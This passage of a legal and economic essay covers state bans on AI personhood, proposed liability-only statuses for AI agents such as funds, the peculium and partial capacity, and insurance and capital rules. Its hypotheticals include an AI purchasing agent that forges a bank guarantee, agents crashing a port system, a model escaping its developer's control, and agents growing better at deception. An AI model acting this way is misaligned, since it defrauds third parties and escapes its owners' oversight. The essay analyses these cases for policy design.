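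A Missouri committee voted 9 to 0 for HB 1746 on 30 March, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The tracker Ungovr reports that the bill died when the session ended, and attributes this to pressure from the Trump administration to leave AI to federal law and to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money. If that account is right, the bill's failure is poor evidence that legislators had doubts about denying AI personhood.

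Wisconsin held a hearing on AB 959 on 4 February 2026 and recorded no vote. Ohio's bill is still formally pending because the two-year session runs to the end of 2026, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) lists no hearing after 13 November 2025. TechNet, a technology industry group, testified against the bill, and the Alliance for Secure AI testified in favour.

Counts of these laws vary because people count different things. The AI Frontiers article counts four bans, including the two laws that only define "person", and twelve states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. SAN counted three bans before Tennessee acted. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* mentions only Idaho and Utah, and so does Liebman, who excludes North Dakota because its law merely defines a word. Tennessee would be excluded for the same reason, so the total would still be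 two. The Regulatory Review gives "at least nine" states, but that combines laws with bills and treats Tennessee's as pending. A count is hard to interpret unless the writer specifies whether it includes definitions and failed bills.

### Why sponsors want them

The early bans had little to do with AI. Nichols told Idaho's legislators that groups were using personhood to keep people from using natural resources, and that farm businesses feared legal rights for livestock. When a colleague asked whether this was causing problems in Idaho, she replied that no such efforts existed there and that her bill was "proactive". Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, got the idea from a constituent and at first thought it "silly". He changed his mind after reading about environmental campaigns, and cited a river in Brazil and an elephant in New York. In Washington State, a legislator proposed a similar ban three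 months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. His bill, like others in South Carolina and Missouri, used Utah's list of eleven items, which includes both AI and weather.

Norm Thurston, a Utah representative, gave a practical reason for this opposition when he pointed out that animals with the rights of persons would need guardians, and that the state could protect them from cruelty without appointing any. An AI that cannot speak reliably for itself in court would also need a guardian. But this is an argument against full personhood, not against a fund that a human trustee could manage.

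The sponsors' best reason for the bans is accountability, which concerns AI directly. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes Claggett's bill as an attempt to outlaw the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it". Maynard, in Oklahoma, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The worry is reasonable, because companies could shift blame to an AI person with no money to pay damages. Denying personhood prevents this, but it doesn't settle which human pays. If a broker, a software firm and a customer all blame one another for an agent's mistake, Idaho's law doesn't determine who is liable, while Ohio's bill is at least meant to address that question.

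Some sponsors also give religious reasons. Claggett has cited *imago Dei*, the belief that only humans bear the image of God, and expects AI to be "forever and always" non-sentient. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026), Maynard believes that rights come from the Creator, not from government, and that people must never raise machines to the status of those they serve. In Missouri, the president of a group called the Freedom Principle made a related case for human dignity (Keelin, *Witness Appearance Form*, 2026). These beliefs give those who hold them a good reason not to treat an AI as a natural person. They have less bearing on juristic persons such as companies, which can own property even though nobody supposes they bear God's image.

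Tennessee's sponsors also cited child safety. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) refers to deaths linked to AI companions, as well as to chatbots on election ballots and robots as chief executives. Denying AI personhood does not prevent that harm, because a teenager attached to a chatbot will have the same conversation with it whether or not state law counts it as a person. Legislators can address the danger directly. Maynard included protections for minors in his package of AI measures, and Wisconsin had a separate bill on AI that simulates relationships with children, which failed in March 2026 according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 965* (2026).

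Cole Christensen, who sponsored North Dakota's ban, gave two reasons for it. In Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), he spoke of protecting the rights of human beings as AI spread. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* quotes him as fearing that groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out" Congress and the state legislatures. The first reason doesn't depend on the second, which assumes a plot he gave no evidence for in that article.

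### The case against blanket bans

In their AI Frontiers article, Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola call the bans premature. They accept that some rights would be dangerous to give an AI, but object that banning every legal status may rule out useful ones.

They concede that the laws have little immediate effect, because AI had no rights to lose. The bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own, which American judges can arguably do because their decisions help to make the law. This concession weakens the case both for and against the bans, because if judges were unlikely to recognise AI persons anyway, the sponsors gained little and the states gave up little.

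Alexander and Caviola answer that laws are difficult to undo, and that a state might one day need a status that gives capable AI agents a reason to obey the law. How difficult a ban would be to undo depends on its wording. Tennessee's legislature could create a liability-only status by drafting around one definition. Ohio's bill would be a greater obstacle because it would void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable." A later statute could override it, but supporters would first have to persuade their colleagues to reverse a principle the state had deliberately adopted.

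The article itself suggests that taking part in democracy as voters might align AI agents with human civic norms. This is hard to accept because the article offers no evidence for it, and a legislature would need far more than a possibility before it gave the vote to something that anyone can copy.

The objection about consciousness is stronger, but it applies to fewer texts. Ohio's bill declares AI systems non-sentient "for all purposes" under state law, and Missouri's has a similar clause. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, points out in The Regulatory Review that legislatures often write scientific findings into law, as with the definition of death, but that those findings rest on broad agreement. There is no such agreement about AI sentience. In a survey he cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI would have some form of inner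 experience within a decade. Rost doesn't think these figures require precautionary rules, and he says no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The declaration may well be true of today's AI, but it would also apply to systems built in 2040, and a court would have to follow it whatever the evidence by then.

Declaring that AI is not sentient also adds nothing to accountability. The owner of a guard dog can be liable for a bite even though everyone agrees that the dog is conscious. Legislators could delete the non-sentience clause from the Ohio bill and keep every liability rule.

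Rost fears that the bans could discourage research as well. He compares them with the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which stopped the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, yet he reports that funding for such research fell by 96 per cent and that the shortage lasted 24 years. The comparison is weak, as Rost partly admits, because the AI bans place no conditions on research funding.

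His remedy, a sunset clause under which a law lapses unless the legislature renews it, is better than his analogy. None of the laws or bills he reviewed has one. He suggests that Oklahoma's bill expire after ten years, or at least require a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. The sponsors would give up little by adding a sunset clause, because AI would still be an object in law if the legislature forgot to renew the ban.

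Challenging a ban in court has not worked so far. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, sued over Utah's law in January 2025 on grounds that included the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May without ruling on whether the law was valid, because the dispute was not one it could decide. Opponents will probably have more success with legislators.

### Limits that could stand alone

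Legislators who share only some of the sponsors' fears can pass part of a blanket ban. Ohio's bill puts marriage, company roles, property and liability in separate sections, and most of them would work without the general denial of personhood. A state that wanted to ban only AI marriage could enact the marriage section and the definition of AI. Alexander and Caviola propose a similar law, limited to marriages between humans and AI, including those performed elsewhere.

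Missouri's clause on property and financial accounts is the most useful one to extract. It would need to come with the definition of AI and the rule that gives the assets to a human or a recognised organisation. A drafter should change that rule to name one owner, such as whoever deployed the agent, so that the developer, deployer and operator don't fight over the money. The clause should also exempt any fund that the law reserves for paying victims. Otherwise, it would prohibit the liability-only status as well as private wealth held by an AI. The separate provision that AI cannot bear liability would have to be removed for the same reason.

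Neither the Ohio bill nor Missouri's HB 1746 has a clause on voting. Both rely on the general denial of personhood to keep AI from voting, so a drafter who removed that denial would have to add a voting ban. The bills do not mention the stock market either, though "financial accounts" would presumably include a brokerage account.

AI Frontiers proposes targeted bans in a single sentence, which suggests banning only AI voting, or "AI access to bank accounts or the stock market". The article does not explain whether a state should pass one of these bans or all three, who would enforce them, or what the penalty would be. "Access" is the hardest word to interpret. A freight broker's AI agent that pays port fees from the broker's account has access to a bank account, although it owns none of the money. A ban on access would stop the payment, but a ban on ownership would not.

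## Choosing a legal form for a liability-only status

A legislature that wants to compensate the victims of AI agents without giving the agents private-law rights has at least four legal forms available. It could give the agent duties but no rights, make it an "electronic person" backed by a fund, attach a limited fund to it as Roman masters did for their slaves, or give it partial legal capacity, a concept from German law. It could also leave the agent's status unchanged and make a company strictly liable for what the agent does, even if nobody at the company was at fault.

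Suppose a small importer rents an AI purchasing agent from a large developer and tells it to buy copper cheaply. Nobody tells it to break the law. The agent emails a supplier a forged bank guarantee, and the supplier ships copper worth $2 million. By the time anyone discovers the forgery, the importer has resold the copper and spent most of the proceeds. It has $600,000 left and no other debts. The developer could easily pay the $2 million.

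### What the supplier can collect without a new status

The agent's contract binds the importer, which owes the supplier the full price but can pay only $600,000. The supplier could cancel the contract for fraud instead, but canceling would no longer recover the copper.

The developer has the money but never dealt with the supplier. American law generally imposes no duty to avoid accidentally causing others purely financial loss, so a negligence claim against the developer would probably fail. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests relaxing that rule for developers and deployers whose agents cause the loss by acting unlawfully.

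The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive would not help the copper supplier recover its unpaid invoice either. The directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A pedestrian whose leg is broken by a delivery robot could claim under it. But only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, lost data and damage to property that they do not use solely for business.

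A strict liability law could close this gap, but it needs a test for which losses count, because the law shouldn't compensate a supplier for money lost to an agent that drives a hard bargain. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill with a workable test. It would make the developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to third parties if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime had an adult human done it. Forging a guarantee meets this test, unlike hard bargaining. If such a law covered financial loss, the supplier would collect its $2 million from the developer, and the agent would still be an object in law.

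### Legal duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues would make an AI agent a "legal actor", which would bear only duties and whose actions the law would treat as its own. They agree that we should blame the stabber and not the knife for a stabbing, but they think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could perceive that it was about to be used for murder.

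The supplier would still sue the importer rather than the agent, which has no money. The importer could be liable much as an employer can be for wrongs its employees commit at work, under the rule called *respondeat superior*. It is uncertain whether that rule applies to AI today. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not "agents" at common law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. It lists the agents' lack of legal personhood among the questions that decide who is liable when they do harm.

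A further problem is that an employer is liable in this way only if the employee has committed a wrong, and an agent that owes no duties cannot commit one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, argues that imposing duties on the agent would solve this. He also considers a simpler alternative, the "Fictive Approach", which asks, as the Rhode Island test does, whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. He objects that agents may soon copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once and communicate in artificial languages, so jurors would have to judge conduct no human is capable of. The approach also fails for any rule that applies only to AI.

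A forged guarantee raises neither difficulty. But suppose 300 copies of the agent had each placed a small order on credit, each order honest on its own, and had together emptied the supplier's warehouse before the first bill was due. It is hard to say what a human who did that would be guilty of, and a duty written for AI agents would be more useful.

Fraud also requires intent, and many people doubt that software can have it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that much of what the law means by an intention is a plan or disposition to pursue some end, and that courts already infer human intentions from outward signs. If an agent looked up the format of a real guarantee before forging one, a court could infer intent from that.

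This form provides no money to pay claims, so the supplier wins its case and still collects only $600,000. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that sanctions are weak against companies with few assets, and that lawless behaviour becomes harder to detect as agents get better at deception. For high-stakes uses, above all in government, they would therefore require developers to show that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it. The form is at least easy to end, because the importer can switch the agent off and there is nothing to wind up.

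### An electronic person backed by a fund

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is the best-known source for this form. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study six options:

- compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robot, as for cars
- a fund to pay for damage that no insurance covers
- limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into a fund or shares in the insurance
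- a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot
- a public register linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with it can look up who contributed and what the limits are
- electronic personality "in the long run" for the most sophisticated robots

The first five do not depend on the sixth. Parliament also noted that, at least for now, responsibility had to lie with a human, not a robot.

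Suppose the register shows a fund of $1 million for the purchasing agent, separate from the importer's own money. The supplier sues the electronic person and collects the $1 million. If the importer is fully liable for the rest, the supplier gets another $600,000. If the importer has limited its liability by paying into the fund, the supplier gets nothing more.

It is unclear which result Parliament wanted. Paragraph 52 of the resolution opposes any restriction on the extent of damages "in cases other than those of damage to property", and lawyers could dispute whether a loss from fraud is damage to property. Parliament's list of what makes a robot "smart" also includes "at least a minor physical support", so a purchasing agent running in somebody else's data centre may not qualify as a smart robot in the first place.

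The resolution does not specify who could end an electronic person's existence. The authority that keeps the register is the obvious candidate, once it has paid all claims.

### A fund modelled on the Roman peculium

Novelli and colleagues describe Roman law as treating slaves as things that could be sold, not as participants in legal dealings. Yet masters wanted slaves to run shops and ships, and nobody would trade with a slave if the deal was unenforceable. The *peculium*, a sum of money or other property that the slave managed and the master owned, was part of the solution. The Society for Computers and Law's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* describes the resulting law as a balance between protecting masters from the debts of errant slaves and assuring traders that they would be paid.

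Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, complains that scholars and policymakers often confuse agenthood, the ability to act with legal effect, with personhood. He urges them to consider new forms of liability for the contracts that robots make. Izumo, in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, considers electronic personhood premature and turns to Pagallo's suggestion of a digital peculium. For the purchasing agent, the peculium would be an account that the importer owns and sets aside for the agent to trade with.

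How much a Roman master owed depended on how much authority he had given. Digital Bytes' *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* summarises the jurist Gaius's account, in which a master could owe more than the fund held if he had ordered the transaction or put the slave in charge of a business or ship. Under that rule, the supplier can collect the $1 million in the fund and then the importer's $600,000, because the importer appointed the agent as its buyer. If the importer had engaged the agent only to compare prices, and the agent had bought copper unprompted, the supplier could collect only from the fund. This is a better rule than a flat cap because an owner's risk increases with the authority it gives the agent.

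A modern drafter would have to change two details of the peculium. A Roman master could deduct whatever the slave owed him before outside creditors received anything, whereas a compensation fund should pay victims first. The peculium was also designed for contracts. For a wrong such as theft, the master could either pay the damages or hand over the slave, but handing over a copy of the purchasing agent would not compensate a supplier who is owed $2 million. The statute should therefore make the fund cover wrongs as well as contracts.

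The idea's origin in slavery is repellent. O'Keefe and colleagues, whose legal actors would also have duties without rights, reject slavery as a model. A legislature can adopt the accounting without the analogy. It could call the money a reserved fund, and the agent would need no rights over it.

### Partial legal capacity

German lawyers use the term *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, for an entity that has only the legal capacities it needs for a particular purpose. For example, a human being gains full legal capacity at birth, but an unborn child can already inherit if it is later born alive. Jan-Erik Schirmer and Gunther Teubner, both German law professors, have proposed a status of this kind for software agents.

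This status would mainly give an AI the legal capacity to act for somebody else. An importer's AI purchasing agent, for example, could make a binding declaration on the importer's behalf, and the importer would be responsible for the agent's wrongs much as it would be for a human buyer's. The agent would own nothing and could not sue. The importer could end the arrangement by withdrawing the agent's authority, as it could with an employee.

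Under partial capacity, the supplier gets the same result as under duties without personhood. It has a clear claim against the importer and collects $600,000. But partial capacity also explains, in contract law, why a deal made by the agent binds the importer even when no human intended it. That explanation is helpful in legal systems where this question is hard to resolve, but it adds little in the United States, where statutes already bind the user.

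| Form | Who is sued | What pays | Rights the AI gets | Who can end it | Supplier collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Importer | Importer's assets | None | No status to end | $600,000 |
| Strict liability for the deployer | Importer | Importer's assets and any insurance | None | No status to end | $600,000 if uninsured |
| Strict liability for the developer | Developer | Developer's assets | None | No status to end | $2 million |
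| Duties without personhood | Importer | Importer's assets | None | Importer, by switching the agent off | $600,000 |
| Electronic person | The AI, and the importer unless a cap protects it | The fund, then perhaps the importer's assets | To hold the fund, and perhaps to deal with others | Unsettled; presumably the register's keeper | $1 million with a cap, $1.6 million without |
| Peculium | Importer | The fund, then the importer's assets if it gave the agent authority | None; the importer owns the fund | Importer, once it has settled all claims | $1.6 million, or $1 million if the agent had no authority to buy |
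| Partial legal capacity | Importer | Importer's assets | To act for the importer | Importer, by withdrawing authority | $600,000 |

The supplier's recovery depends on whether there is a fund and whether the developer is liable, and hardly at all on how the law describes the agent. A legislature could add developer liability to any of these forms, bringing the total up to $2 million. It could also attach a fund to any of them, though it would have to decide separately how large the fund should be.

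### How the European proposal fared

Parliament's resolution was a request, not a bill, and the Commission never proposed electronic personality. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission against the idea. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also rejected each of the available models, because a robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, while companies and trusts need people to run them.

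The Commission then asked an expert group on liability and new technologies for advice. The group reported in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The harm they cause can generally be traced to risks taken by an existing person or company, and where it can't, the group preferred new rules for people and companies to the creation of a new kind of legal person.

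Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, takes four reasons for the failure from a 2020 study by Andrea Bertolini. The proposal had no clear criteria for which robots would qualify, its accountability safeguards were weak, industry disliked the legal uncertainty, and nobody had worked out the details. Brensing concludes that the opposition was practical rather than philosophical. That is only partly right, since the signatories of the 2018 letter objected on both ethical and legal grounds.

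In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, attributes the withdrawal to a lack of agreement among member states and to resistance from companies that feared litigation and limits on innovation. He also sees it as a turn away from "speculative constructs" such as electronic personhood. That interpretation is unconvincing, because the directive concerned the liability of people and companies and would not have made any AI a person. The withdrawal leaves cases like the copper fraud, which the revised Product Liability Directive does not cover, to the national law of each member state.

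### The liability-shield objection

The most serious objection to an electronic person comes from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who argued in 2017 that it would work mainly as a liability shield. In Brensing's account of their argument, companies would use artificial persons to shift responsibility away from themselves.

In the copper case, limited liability would let the importer and the developer pay $1 million into the fund between them and have no financial reason to prevent losses above that amount. They might prefer a reckless agent, since they would share in its profits and the supplier would bear the losses above the cap. An ordinary company creates the same temptation, but it has directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that a corporation's legal responsibility remains tied to identifiable humans. An electronic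 person need not have any humans who answer for it in this way.

The objection holds against any status that replaces the owner's liability, but not against one that adds a fund and leaves the owner liable for whatever the fund doesn't cover. Whether a status caps the owner's liability therefore deserves more attention than whether it calls the AI a "person".

Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, accepts the danger and tries to design a legal status that avoids it. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a forum post that misspells her name, quotes and discusses her chapter. Many scholars assume that an AI should get more rights and duties as it becomes more autonomous. Banteka points out that developers would then have the most protection for their most autonomous systems, which are the ones they are least able to control. She would instead give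 an AI narrower legal personhood the more autonomous, aware or intentional it is.

The post illustrates this with two cases in which an electricity grid goes down. In the first, a chatbot tells a user how to take down the local grid, and the user does it. In the second, an autonomous model takes the grid down by itself. On the usual scale, the developer is liable in the first case but not the second. Banteka's scale reverses this, which gives a developer a strong reason to test an autonomous model before releasing it.

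Banteka is right about the incentive. Her scale would make the purchasing agent's personhood narrow and leave the companies behind it exposed to liability, as they should be. But it would also shield the chatbot's developer, and there is no obvious reason to do that just because the product is less autonomous. A court would also have to measure autonomy, and developers would have reason to describe their systems as simple tools for as long as the law rewarded that description. The post also raises the case of a model that permanently escapes its developer's control. It is unclear whether the developer is liable for everything the model ever does, and who pays once the developer is bankrupt or dead. An inverted scale does not resolve this, because it relies on the incentives of a developer who is still around.

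Brensing, an independent researcher, replies with a proposal that restores human control and does not make the AI itself a legal person. An AI would run the daily business of an operating company, which could own assets and make contracts. A holding company above it, controlled by a natural person, would have a veto, the power to shut the AI down and "ultimate legal liability". Crimes, security breaches and certain other events would automatically suspend the AI's autonomy. He says a pilot company in Cyprus is under development.

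He argues that the present arrangement hides responsibility more than his would, because developers, operators and data providers can all blame one another. This argument has some merit. Under his proposal, the copper supplier would know which company to sue without first having to find out which of several firms had caused the forgery.

The supplier might still not get paid, because a holding company can have as little money as its subsidiary and Brensing requires no minimum capital or insurance. To answer the shield objection, he relies on courts reaching the human at the top by "piercing the corporate veil", which means setting limited liability aside when somebody has used a company to dodge legal obligations. The objectors distrust this rule. The supplier would also have to prove the dodging, and an importer that honestly underestimated its agent has not dodged anything.

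Brensing's model is also much broader than a liability-only status. The operating company would have private-law rights, and half its net profit would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. He sees it as an advantage that an arbitrary shutdown would expose the holding company to legal costs and reputational damage. Whether an AI should manage a company is a separate question from who pays for its frauds. A legislature that only wants to compensate suppliers should not adopt the whole model to get a named defendant.

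### When a status adds something to strict liability

If the law makes a solvent developer or deployer strictly liable, a new legal status for the AI usually doesn't help the victim further. Baeyaert points out more generally that a legislature can assign liability through existing doctrines without making the AI a person. Arguments for a new status therefore have to rest on situations where those doctrines fail.

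Insolvency is one case where a separate fund could help. If the importer and the developer were both bankrupt, the supplier would benefit from a fund that their other creditors could not touch. But compulsory insurance offers the same protection, provided that the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The European Parliament modelled its insurance scheme on motor insurance, which has paid accident victims for generations without making cars legal persons.

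Insurance is also the useful part when the dispute is about who caused the harm. Parliament wanted robot insurance to take account of everyone in the chain, so that a victim would not have to wait for the dispute to be settled. The insurer could pay the supplier first and then recover the money from whichever company was at fault.

A legal status is more useful when the agent's conduct has no human equivalent, as with the 300 small orders. Strict liability for conduct that would be wrongful if a human did it may not cover those orders, but duties written for AI agents could. Such duties require only the "legal actor" status described by O'Keefe and colleagues. O'Keefe mentions as an advantage that once the law recognises an entity and imposes duties on it, granting it rights becomes easier, but a legislature that wants a narrow status should count that as a disadvantage.

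The strongest case is an agent with money and no owner. Suppose the importer dissolved years ago, nobody has paid for insurance since, and the agent is still trading through an account that holds $3 million. Strict liability is useless because there is nobody to impose it on. The supplier needs a rule that lets a court seize the account, much as courts can arrest a ship whose owners are out of reach. Even then, the agent needs no right to own the money or to keep trading. The law can treat the account as a fund for claims, appoint a human to defend it, and give whatever is left to the state.

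A statute for ordinary cases could therefore be short. It would make the deployer strictly liable for harm from an AI agent's conduct if that conduct would be unlawful for a human or breaches a duty written for AI agents. The developer would be liable for whatever the deployer cannot pay. The statute would require insurance or a reserved fund, let victims claim directly from either, and provide that a payment from the fund does not release anyone from liability for the rest. A separate clause would cover ownerless accounts. The statute would not need the word "person", and omitting it would avoid a conflict with the definitions in Tennessee and North Dakota.

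## Making liability change behaviour

A fund or an insurer can pay the copper supplier after the fraud. Liability can also prevent some frauds, if the people who could stop them expect to pay for failing to do so. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers prevention the better reason for making businesses hold assets or insurance, because lawsuits are an expensive way to get money to victims. He cites a national survey of the American tort system, which handles claims for civil wrongs. In that survey, victims received only 42 per cent of what defendants paid.

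Liability could make an AI agent's owner more careful, or it could change what the agent itself does. Economists understand the first effect well, but the second depends on facts about AI systems that nobody has yet established.

### What the owner stands to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled a business that can cause more harm than it can pay for. The model has four quantities: *x* is what the owner spends on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident given that spending, *h* is the harm an accident would do, and *y* is the value of the owner's assets. The total cost to everyone is the care plus the average harm, or *x + p(x)h*. If the law makes the owner pay for any harm it causes, the owner looks for the level of care that minimises

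*x + p(x) × min(y, h)*

where *min(y, h)* is the smaller of the assets and the harm. An owner with enough assets to cover the harm faces the full cost and takes the right amount of care. An owner with less treats the harm as if it were only as large as its assets. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 sees no difference between causing a $100,000 accident and causing a $30,000 one.

Suppose the freight broker's agents have a 5 per cent chance each year of crashing a port's booking system, which would cost the port $10 million. For $200,000 a year, the broker could run software that checks the agents' planned actions and blocks dangerous ones, which would cut the chance to 1 per cent. Average yearly harm would fall by $400,000, from $500,000 to $100,000. That is more than the software costs, so the broker ought to buy it, but whether it does depends on its assets.

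| Broker's assets | Average yearly payout without the software | Average yearly payout with it | Saving | Worth $200,000 to the broker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | No |
| $5 million | $250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | Breaks even |
| $10 million or more | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | Yes |

The break-even is $5 million because the software removes 4 percentage points of risk, and 4 per cent of $5 million is $200,000. Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than cash. If the broker pays for care in cash, it has that much less to lose in an accident. This makes care slightly cheaper for a company that an accident would bankrupt anyway, and here it lowers the break-even to $4.95 million.

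Low assets also distort the decision whether to use the agents. Suppose they earn the broker $150,000 a year before any spending on safety. Even with the software, they cost $300,000 a year on average ($200,000 for the software and $100,000 in harm), so the broker should not use them. But a broker with $1 million in assets skips the software, pays out an average of $50,000 a year, and keeps the other $100,000.

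A negligence rule, which makes the broker pay only if it was careless, gives it a stronger incentive to take care. A broker that buys the software owes nothing even if an accident happens, so buying it saves the broker 5 per cent of its assets instead of 4, and the break-even falls to $4 million. But the port bears the loss whenever a careful broker's agents crash its system. A court would also have to decide what proper care was, with little accepted practice to go by because the technology is so new. A legislature that prefers strict liability, so that every victim has a claim, has more reason to worry about companies with few assets.

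### Insurance and minimum capital

A broker with $1 million could buy insurance, but it has little reason to. Full cover without the software would cost about $500,000 a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm that the port would otherwise bear. The argument for making insurance compulsory is that the companies that most need it are the least likely to buy it.

Compulsory insurance works better if the insurer can check whether the broker has the software. The insurer would then charge about $100,000 with it and $500,000 without it, so the broker would save $400,000 by spending $200,000 on the software, just as a rich broker would. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured broker has no reason to buy the software.

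In that case the requirement can do harm. A broker with $6 million and no insurance would buy the software, because it saves $240,000 in average payouts. If the law made the broker take out full cover from an insurer that could not monitor it, the broker would no longer buy the software. Partial cover can have a similar effect, because the premium reduces what the owner has left to lose. Shavell gives the example of a person with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium. If a claim exceeds his cover and savings combined, he loses $170,000 instead of $200,000, so he takes less care.

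An insurer can easily confirm that a broker's monitoring software is running, but it is harder to verify that staff act on the software's warnings. A statute could help by requiring companies that deploy AI agents to keep logs and show them to their insurers.

The other option is a minimum level of assets. A $5 million minimum would make the software worth buying for every broker that met it, but it would also exclude some businesses that ought to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the average loss is only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would keep out firms that could easily pay the $100,000. This is why the best minimum in his later model is always lower than the full harm. He finds that an insurance requirement, which a company can also meet from its own assets, does better than a minimum for assets alone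 when insurers can observe how much care a company takes. When they can't, either may do better.

Shavell thinks full compulsory cover is easier to justify for firms than for individuals, because firms can often borrow against future profits to pay the premium. He makes an exception where the likely victims are the firm's own customers, who can refuse to pay much for a service they know is risky. The port could not protect itself this way because it never chose to deal with the broker's agents. A drafter could therefore require cover only for harm to outsiders.

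### Ten companies instead of one

These rules lose much of their effect if the owner can divide its business. Suppose the broker has $5 million, just enough to make the software worth buying, and moves its agents into ten companies with $500,000 each. An accident now puts at risk only the money held by the company whose agent caused it. The chance of an accident somewhere in the group is still 5 per cent a year, but the average annual payout falls from $250,000 to $25,000. The software would now save the group only $20,000, a tenth of its price, even though the group has as much money as before and the port faces the same danger. Splitting into just two companies would also change the decision, because the software would then save only $100,000.

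Businesses have long used subsidiaries in this way, but a conventional company costs money to staff and run. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, has analysed what happens when that cost almost disappears. Solum (2026) reproduces the abstract of Zucca's paper in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Zucca treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and of assets kept separate from the owner's, and asks when such a grant is compatible with efficient care, the level of precaution that minimises the combined cost of precautions and accidents.

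He first argues that owners can create AI entities at almost no cost, which makes capital requirements for each entity ineffective. The broker's 10,000 separate $500 funds had this flaw, since the port could collect from only one of them. Putting five agents in each entity would raise the amount it could collect to only $2,500 against a $10 million loss. Zucca likewise finds that entities of a few units keep most of the liability shield. A flat minimum of $5 million per entity would make splitting expensive, but it would also shut out a small business that wanted to run a single agent.

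### One defect, many accidents

Zucca's second point is that many AI entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect can make all of them cause harm at once. Insurance normally works by pooling separate risks. Among 1,000 drivers who each have a 1 per cent chance of crashing this year, an insurer can expect about ten crashes, and in most years the number will be between four and sixteen. If 1,000 companies use one model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a defect makes them all fail together, the average is still ten accidents a year. But most years have none, and a year in which the defect appears has 1,000, which an insurer that had collected enough for ten could not cover.

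The defect also makes the developer's care matter more than the broker's. If a faulty update causes accidents at all ten of the broker's companies in the same week, each costing $10 million, the victims lose $100 million and the companies have $5 million. The broker could have limited the damage with its checking software, but only the developer could have repaired the model. Zucca says that under current liability rules, a developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. Increasing the broker's capital would not make the developer more careful.

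He compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The lender decides how carefully to check the borrowers, but the investors bear most of the loss if they default. In his comparison, the developer is the lender and the victims are the investors who hold the senior claims. Real investors can demand a higher return when the loans look bad, but the port cannot charge the developer for the risk that its model will fail.

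Securitisation rules address this by making the lender keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. Zucca calculates that a careful developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers (the companies that put the model to work) cannot pay. In the example, deployers leave $95 million unpaid. A 5 per cent share would make the developer liable for $4.75 million of that, while Zucca's standard would make it liable for nearly all of it. If nobody could observe the developer's safety work, the developer would have to bear the full $100 million. A legislature could therefore not expect much effect from copying the 5 per cent rule into a law on AI. The comparison does not show that the rule has failed in securitisation, since, as Zucca acknowledges, it serves a different purpose there.

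### Failures too rare for the rule

A legislature that made developers hold capital might borrow a formula from insurance regulation. Zucca warns about one such formula, the 99.5 per cent standard, which requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 per cent of years.

Suppose that a defect has a 0.4 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm across all the companies that use a model, and otherwise causes none. A developer with no other risks could meet the 99.5 per cent standard with no capital, because the standard excludes the worst 0.5 per cent of years. Yet the average harm is $8 million a year. Halving the risk to 0.2 per cent would prevent an average of $4 million of harm a year, but it would not lower the developer's capital requirement, which is already zero.

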